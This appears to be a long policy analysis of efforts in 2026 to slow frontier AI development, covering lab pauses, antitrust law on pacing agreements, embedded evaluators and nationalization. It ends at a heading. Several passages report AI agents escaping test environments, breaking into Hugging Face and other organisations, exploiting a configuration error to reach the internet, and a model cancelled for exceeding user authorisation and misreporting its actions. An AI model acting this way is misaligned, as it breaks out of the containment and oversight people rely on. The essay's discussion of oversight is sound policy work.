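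In July, senior people as well as ordinary employees signed the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories, who numbered 1,386 by September. The letter did not stop any work, because the signatories wanted help from Washington and did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

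OpenAI had by then begun to hold back some of its own work. After its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted this run on 28 August.

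OpenAI paused some training because of both the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards for such systems during development as well as before release. This is modest evidence that a company's own rules can affect what it does. But rivals had no reason to follow those rules, and 9to5Mac reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common safety standards across the industry and promised to continue with his company's own.

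Anthropic made a similar move over the summer, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its own models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. The company continued to develop models during the pause.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September. Eight days later OpenAI had to suspend training of its most capable models again, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI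 had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into this pause. There was no agreement for it to break. The release is also little evidence of how Anthropic behaved during those eleven days, since the company must have trained the model earlier. Only a rival's training runs would show whether it took advantage of a pause.

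In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at keeping to what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals.

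The cancelled release delayed users' access to a stronger model, but it may have done little to slow OpenAI's research. Two months later, the company was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development, which is the work a slowdown would need to control.

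President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, during OpenAI's pause. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI resumed training two days after signing.

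Commitments like these don't slow anyone down by themselves. They could help indirectly, because an auditor may learn of an AI model before its release. But in the model of pacing, the rival responds to a breach, so the auditor would also have to tell the other companies what it had seen.

### Would they have paused anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused mostly because something had gone wrong in their own systems. A company with no competitors and no concern for the public might have done the same. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would give up part of its lead to reduce a danger it shares with everyone else.

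Meta has treated this kind of self-interest as a reason not to coordinate. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The argument is that each company already has reason to fix an unsafe model without its rivals' consent, because it would otherwise face lawsuits, angry customers and security breaches.

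The events of 2026 support this up to a point. OpenAI stopped training twice, cancelled a release and paid for extra monitoring without anyone forcing it to. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. Self-interest seems to restrain a company when the damage is visible and falls on the company itself.

Self-interest doesn't guarantee a slowdown when firms share the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms have a very strong reason to avoid disaster, since it would destroy all their future profits, yet racing is still an equilibrium over a wide range of risks. A firm can make its own model safer, but it can't remove the risk from a rival's. If it expects the rival to race regardless, slowing down costs it profits and brings only a short period of safety. The model also leaves out harm to everyone else. Companies that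 took that harm into account would find a slowdown easier to sustain, but shareholders may not reward them for it.

Laboratories also need a warning before self-interest can lead them to slow down. OpenAI could respond to the Hugging Face break-in because someone noticed it and the damage was limited. If an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control, its makers would get no such warning.

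### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision in autumn 2026 to delay its next model is harder to explain in this way. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei writes that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. He attributes the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment, and says no incident or suspected incident prompted it. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

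The delay also plausibly set Anthropic back. If the company's pace has doubled, as METR estimates, six weeks equal up to three months of progress at the earlier rate. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google released new models in November.

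According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from improving AI models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. The economists' model does not account for this, because its safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. If pausing frees people to work on safety, the threshold rises faster, and restraint is easier to sustain than it is in the model.

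Anthropic has also adopted a rule aimed at automated research. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, so the exemption could become large.

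Outsiders can't easily check the delay either, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining starts. The one piece of supporting evidence is that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. Tech Trenches accepts that the company changed its schedule in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

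It is less clear that Anthropic sacrificed much. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Only 27 percent of that went on running models for paying customers, and the rest paid for training, research and free users. Slower development could therefore raise profits, at least for a while. Tighter security also protects Anthropic's property, because anyone who stole the model's weights would have the product.

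Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be expensive, but it isn't conclusive. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes.

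So the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses that followed break-ins, but it is short, and it is one decision by one company. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Even Amodei warns that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

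### Promises that nobody can check

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. They also said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported.

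The two executives propose that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. To measure progress, the executives suggest combining perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with other tests. OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures, although competitors may learn from them.

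If every company published such figures promptly, an advance would be harder to hide. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI calculates its scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable while its published score hardly changed. Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check that companies keep to the limits, and they propose no penalty for breaking them.

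## Letting the laboratories agree: the request for an antitrust waiver

Rival laboratories would have to make an agreement to set up checks and penalties, and American competition law may forbid such an agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the government for help with this problem. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, calls this a request for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

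### Amodei's plan and its backers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also fears that within six to twelve months a more capable version of the swarm that broke into Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

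Amodei's case rests on more than the forecast. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. With current models, he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan begins by giving outside evaluators permanent access to each company, like that of employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei calls this access the key to verifying any commitment about pace and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for anyone else.

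Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support. In the last step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes the plan's four levels of agreement with China, which range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

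Rivals responded within hours. In a post that Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reproduces, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. According to Miller, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a variation of it.

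Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not slow automated research.

Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. OpenAI believes its current safety talks don't need one. It may well be right, because talking about safety raises much smaller legal problems than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. But four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. Stan notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

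### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. A company that slows down by itself has not made an agreement, even if it hopes that others will follow. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint needs more than parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy. The four consumers will therefore have to show that the executives who praised one another's posts had also made an agreement.

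Once there is an agreement, courts apply one of two tests. Under the rule of reason, they weigh its benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause could be treated as illegal per se because, in form, it is a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

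The laboratories might want two kinds of agreement. In a warning agreement, they tell each other about attempts to steal their models and dangerous behaviour they find in tests. In a pace cap, each promises to limit the size of the models it trains or to wait a fixed time between frontier models.

The warning agreement leaves every company free to train and sell what it likes. It could still harm competition if the companies also exchanged prices or release dates, but technical facts about an attack reveal little about either. A court would probably apply the rule of reason. The pace cap restricts development directly. It is meant to delay better models, so customers who want them would get less than they would under competition.

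The cap might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it thought price competition would make structures less safe. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The laboratories would be making a similar argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation, with damages of three times the loss and separate suits by the states.

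The more enforceable a pause is, the easier it may be to challenge in court. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. It describes four versions, and all but the voluntary one involve some obligation to pause.

| Version | Who can make a developer pause | Antitrust risk, on Felstead's analysis |
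|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Agreement among developers | The other developers | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor with separate contracts | The auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back the others |
| Legal duty | The government | Little or none, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy |

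Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties all help to maintain a pause, but Felstead points out that they are also evidence of an agreement and its terms. So unless the law changes, laboratories that privately agree to pause are safest in court if nobody can enforce the agreement.

Some of the companies' older promises have the same problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A company can announce such a policy unilaterally, but it would probably need an agreement with the other project to carry it out.

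### The shelter that already exists

American law gives some protection to cooperation between competitors, but most of it suits the warning agreement better than the pace cap.

One protection is the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which a court applies the rule of reason to a restriction that is subordinate to a legitimate joint activity and reasonably necessary for it. If two laboratories tested their models together, a promise to keep a newly found weakness secret until both had fixed it would probably qualify. A general limit on training is harder to defend this way because it is the agreement's main purpose. The laboratories could try to build a real project around the limit, such as a shared alignment programme that needs each partner's best model to stay unchanged while researchers study it. That might justify a short freeze on one model, but hardly an open-ended cap on all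 training.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Members who notify the government are also liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that the act gives only partial protection. The protection is partial because the act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information that members brought into the venture. A shared system for detecting attacks on laboratories could qualify, but a cap on each member's own training is the kind of restriction the definition excludes.

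Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue, and the department answers with a business review letter. In 2014 it used such a letter and a joint policy statement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to reassure companies that wanted to exchange information about cyberattacks. The warning agreement therefore has a good precedent. For a pace cap, even a favourable letter would give limited assurance, because it doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs, and the department can later change its position.

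Until December 2024, companies could also consult the two agencies' guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors. The agencies withdrew them that month without a replacement. The guidelines were never law, but they explained how the agencies distinguished useful collaboration from a disguised cartel. Under them, the agencies would not normally challenge joint research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. A warning agreement could have met that test, or not needed to, because it leaves research competition intact. A cap that included all the leading laboratories would have left few independent efforts outside it, so the guidelines would have protected it less than a cap with fewer members.

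Felstead reports that the agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and that several respondents asked them to protect safety work. An earlier Lawfare article suggested that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such a promise would mostly help the warning agreement, because a court could still treat a pace cap as an illegal limit on output whatever the agencies wrote.

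### What the Schiff-Banks bill would allow

Congress could allow such cooperation by statute. In the Senate, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks have proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would exempt sharing information and assistance on certain AI security risks from antitrust law. It would also exempt agreements to reduce those risks by delaying or limiting AI, including its development and training. The exemption would therefore cover a pace cap as well as a warning agreement.

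The bill's list of risks includes AI that greatly assists with biological or nuclear weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, or weakens people's ability to oversee it and shut it down. AI that improves itself autonomously also counts if this creates a substantial risk of such consequences. The bill therefore covers the danger that prompted Amodei's request.

A cap would have to meet more conditions than a warning. Before starting, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that states the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need approval, but if someone sues, they must prove that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. Any other purpose can account for no more than an insubstantial part of what they did.

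Companies that agreed to slow down together could find it difficult to prove that safety was their only purpose. The slowdown might save each of them billions of dollars in computing costs, and a leader might welcome the chance to keep its position. A plaintiff who found internal emails about either benefit could use them to argue otherwise. A cap tied to a named danger, with a date or test that ends it, would be easier to defend than a general promise to go slower until safety catches up.

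The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include China developing or stealing AI in a way that threatens national security, so an administration opposed to a slowdown could argue that any limit on American laboratories helps China catch up. Alberto quotes President Trump's reply to the pacing proposal, "whoever wins AI wins", in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The exemption would therefore protect companies better from damages claims than from a hostile government.

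The notices would be confidential, and the Justice Department could use them only to decide whether to seek such an injunction. This would protect trade secrets, but the public might not learn what the largest AI companies had agreed to.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in 2026. This was a promising route because Congress passes a defence bill every year, but the 2026 bill moved slowly. The House passed its version by 219 to 206 on 22 July, eight days after the Senate had failed to open debate on its own (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

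Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that in late November lawmakers still hoped to pass a final version by the end of the year, and that much of the argument over AI concerned chip exports to China. It was unclear whether the final text would include the exemption. If Congress doesn't act before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal.

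### Moats and cartels

Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to lead the FTC in 2025, has called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want to keep competitors out. David Sacks, whom Trump named as his AI adviser in 2024, has objected to it as a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would stop new companies before they could grow, and suggests that incumbents also fear open models.

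In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

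Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on how the companies define the slowdown. If the leader is six months ahead and a cap halves everyone's speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's current position. The lead doubles in calendar time but stays the same in terms of progress. If the cap instead stops everyone at a fixed level of capability, the follower can catch up in six months while the leader waits. The moat objection is therefore strong against a cap on speed but much weaker against a cap on capability.

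Small companies have more to fear from rules that apply to everyone. Il Foglio describes Amodei's plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, because a burden that Anthropic has accepted voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. Governments could reasonably address this concern by imposing the costly duties only on developers of the most capable systems. A start-up with a modest model would then not have to pay for evaluators, but it would have to as soon as it became a serious competitor.

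The danger may still be real, since a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. But that profit motive is a good reason not to let the companies write the terms alone. Felstead, who favours legal room for safety agreements, also opposes a general exemption for AI laboratories.

European regulators have already punished companies for agreeing to limit technical progress. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Together with Daimler, they had agreed on tank sizes and refill distances for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They had also let one another know that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The offence was the agreement not to compete on cleaner technology, so the Commission did not need to show that the cooperation broke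 emission limits. It did not object to other parts of the cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank.

American prosecutors had brought a similar case in 1969, when they accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial.

The carmakers agreed to do less to protect the public, while the laboratories would be agreeing to take fewer risks with the public's safety, and a court may find this difference important. But a pact on AI safety could become like the carmakers' agreement if the laboratories set a common standard and assure each other that nobody will exceed it. A company that would have competed on safety would then have no reason to. The agreement should therefore set a minimum for safety work and leave every member free to do more. An American waiver would not suspend European law, so companies that sell their models in Europe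 would need separate protection there.

### What would make the companies keep their word

An exemption makes an agreement lawful but does not require anyone to join it, and the Schiff and Banks text contains no penalty for a company that joins and then cheats. The exemption raises the payoff from mutual restraint, to 12 in the earlier example, but does not change the chance of a timely response.

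A lawful agreement could at least be a contract with a fine for breach. The fine is useful even if it comes too late to stop the defector's research, provided the defector still has to obey the courts. Suppose inspectors eventually discover 80 percent of breaches, but the other companies respond in time to only 24 percent. With payoffs of 16 for defecting alone and 4 for defecting and meeting a timely response, defection is worth 13.1 on average before any fine. A fine of 1.4 is enough to make it no better than the 12 from compliance:

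(13.1 − 12) / 0.8 = 1.4.

If automated research raises the payoff from defecting alone to 28, defection is worth 22.2 on average and the fine has to reach 12.8, which is more than the entire payoff from compliance. A fine this large could bankrupt a company, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above a reasonable estimate of the damage. Contracts may therefore be enough to deter companies from defecting for ordinary commercial gains, but too weak to deter them when automated research raises the gains this much.

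The other members could also punish a defector jointly by refusing to sell it computing power or cloud services. But competition law is strict about boycotts, and the bill's protection for sharing information and assistance expressly does not permit them. The bill's separate protection for slowdowns doesn't mention boycotts, so companies that punished a defector together would be taking a legal risk.

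### What evaluators can see and whom they can tell

Embedded evaluators who see training runs as they happen could cut how long a company can race in secret to a few weeks. To enforce a pace cap, their contracts would need to require them to promptly report any breach to the other members or to a government, in addition to the incident reports that Amodei wants.

A shared auditor might tell members only whether a company is within the cap, without revealing the company's methods or plans. This would protect trade secrets and lower the risk that the companies use the inspections to coordinate prices or products.

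Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi argues that the laboratories are not providing the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A company that meant to cheat could give the same reason for keeping evaluators away from the project it wanted to hide.

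Evaluators will also make mistakes. If they checked five laboratories every three months and wrongly reported a breach in 2 percent of checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 33 percent. If a single alarm released everyone from the cap, the agreement might not last long. A panel could review each alarm before anyone resumed training, but the review would use up part of the response window, so the members would have to agree on deadlines for it in advance.

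Some rules are much easier to check than others. The New Indian Express objects to Amodei's comparison between a limit on AI's self-improvement and the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can see how fast a model is improving its successor. Evaluators inside can see more but may still not see enough, since METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, a rule limiting research to twice its previous speed would lead to repeated disputes.

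A waiting period is easier to enforce. Amodei's second essay proposes a legal limit of this kind, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* puts the possible wait at 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to help develop its successors. An evaluator with access to the logs could check when the company finished the model and when researchers first used it.

The cost of this rule rises with the danger it addresses. If a new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days sets the company back by

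W × (1 − 1/s) days.

A 60-day wait causes a delay of 10 days if the new model speeds up research by a fifth, 30 days if it doubles the speed, and 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. A company could still get around the rule, for example by describing a new model as a minor update of an old one, so evaluators would need the authority to decide what counts as new.

The evaluators' independence matters too. The American Conservative notes that some of METR's money comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, is now an Anthropic employee, and his wife is Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives an evaluator a strong financial reason not to anger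 its client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) suggests that this danger is real and that better rules can reduce it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In a field experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. Laboratories could likewise pay into a fund from which a government or an independent board hires evaluators, though an assessment of AI research is much harder to repeat than a pollution reading.

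### What a government would have to add

Amodei's comparison with banks leaves out that bank supervisors work for agencies that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas an evaluator invited by a company can only report. Even legal powers don't help if nobody uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. For AI, someone would need both the authority to stop a training run and a duty to decide quickly.

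By November 2026 Amodei was asking for a law requiring tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The law would also make it possible to block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. He argues that a single company can endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary promises.

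A statute would solve several problems that a waiver leaves open. It could bind Meta, or any other company that refused to join. It could punish a breach by stopping the work instead of only imposing a financial penalty. As Felstead notes, companies that obeyed it would not need an antitrust exemption. But the government would still depend on evaluators to find breaches, and a president who wanted to win the race could decline to enforce the limits.

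The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House on 23 July, would do part of this. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These duties would help detect a breach, but they would not limit the pace of development. Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

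### The competitors outside the agreement

Neither a waiver nor an American statute would bind developers in China. If American laboratories were eight months ahead and agreed to work at half speed while Chinese laboratories continued at full speed, the lead would disappear after 16 months, within the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. As the lead shrank, every American company would have a stronger reason to leave the agreement.

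Amodei's answer is to slow China as well, by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and protecting American models from theft. If this reduced Chinese laboratories to three-quarters of their normal speed, the same lead would last 32 months. But The New Indian Express calls it contradictory to ask for a slowdown and a wider lead at once. It uses Roussel and colleagues' model to argue that a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips.

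The model's formula is more favorable to Amodei's proposal. In the earlier example, the laggard held back only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 2.1 times as bad as a safe win was good. Racing while its rival paused gave it a speed advantage of 0.75. If having fewer chips cut that advantage to 0.25, the threshold would fall to 0.3. Even if the controls also made the laggard certain to lose under a mutual pause, the threshold would be only about 0.5. This calculation extends the paper's argument, which doesn't model chip supplies, and leaves out how China might react. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Controls that make cheating less rewarding could therefore also make Chinese leaders less willing to negotiate.

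## Government takeover and a single national project

A government that can order AI companies to slow down doesn't need them to trust one another. It could get that power by owning the companies, merging their research into one national project, or controlling what they may do while they remain privately owned. Writers on AI policy call all three nationalization, and the last one soft nationalization.

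### Three forms of control

Under outright ownership, the state holds enough shares to appoint each company's directors. If it owns two rival laboratories, it gains nothing when one merely takes the other's place. In the earlier example, an owner of both would get a combined 20 if both held back, 16 if only one raced and 12 if both did. It would therefore tell both to hold back, even though either laboratory would have gained by defecting if it were independent. But common ownership does not ensure a slowdown. If automated research raises the payoff from racing alone to 28, the owner does best by stopping one laboratory and letting the other race.

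A national project merges the staff, chips and models of several companies. This leaves no other domestic laboratory to defect, provided the government also stops newcomers from buying enough chips to start a rival. The merged project could move faster than any of the original laboratories. If three equal laboratories pooled their chips, and the pace of research rose with the square root of computing power, the project would move 1.7 times as fast as each had alone. It could also keep to the old pace with a third of the chips and use the rest for safety work, so the effect of a merger depends on what the people in charge want.

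Under soft control, the government might require licences for large training runs, write conditions into its contracts, impose security rules or use emergency powers. The companies would remain rivals and each would still want to get ahead, so officials would have to catch cheating in time. A government can impose harsher penalties than a private agreement can, because it can shut down a training run, cut off a company's chips and prosecute its managers.

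None of the three forms binds a laboratory in another country.

### From the "Project" to gradual control

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the American government would be running a superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He expected an arrangement closer to defence contracting than to expropriation, with the leading companies joining more or less voluntarily and a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. He thought start-ups could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies and should not command it.

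His argument also applies to a slowdown. A country with a lead of a year or two could spend some of it on safety, but a country two months ahead would have little time to spare. Automated research weakens this argument. If it makes the follower's research three times as fast, a leader that is 12 months ahead can pause for only four months before the follower catches up. A leader that is two months ahead can pause for about 20 days.

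A lead is also worth little if rivals can steal it. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year researching their report *America's Superintelligence Project* for the security firm Gladstone AI, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that China may learn of an advance before the American government does. One former researcher told them that laboratories try to stop technical staff from talking to officials.

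Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and parts of the report are redacted, so outsiders can't check it. The report dates from April 2025, and Anthropic has since moved its sensitive models to isolated computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News. Still, if Harris and Harris are even partly right, a slowdown without better security would give thieves more time.

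The project they describe would need new data centres with security built in from the start, and replacing Chinese components would take years. They want the project to assess its methods of controlling AI before it decides which capabilities to build, but they weigh this against an "imperative for speed". They also want the project to help disrupt rival projects abroad. A government that followed their advice would end the race between American companies in order to race harder against China, not to slow AI development.

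Cheng and Katzke argued in 2024 that a single consolidated project was unlikely. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI research was closely tied to the rest of their business. Officials also didn't need to own a laboratory to control what they cared about most, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and foreign access. Cheng and Katzke therefore expected the government to take one measure after another as its security worries grew, and to nationalize completely only as a last resort.

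These obstacles might shrink in an emergency, since a government that believed superintelligence was months away could probably find the money and the votes. More important for a slowdown, they also expected the United States not to slow frontier development without an international agreement that included rivals such as China. If they are right, government control could become extensive without slowing anyone down.

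The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides a gradual government takeover into stages. The government first demands information, through reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then requires permission for some activities and gets access to training runs. Later it builds the laboratories into its own operations, with classified projects and priority access to hardware and power.

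A slowdown needs at least the second stage, because reporting a training run doesn't stop it. The third stage could make a slowdown harder, since military and intelligence agencies that depend on the newest models will want better ones. The article lists events that could push Washington towards the third stage or beyond, including a major training run that officials learn about too late. If an American company secretly defected, the government might therefore impose the controls that would have prevented the defection.

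### What American law allows

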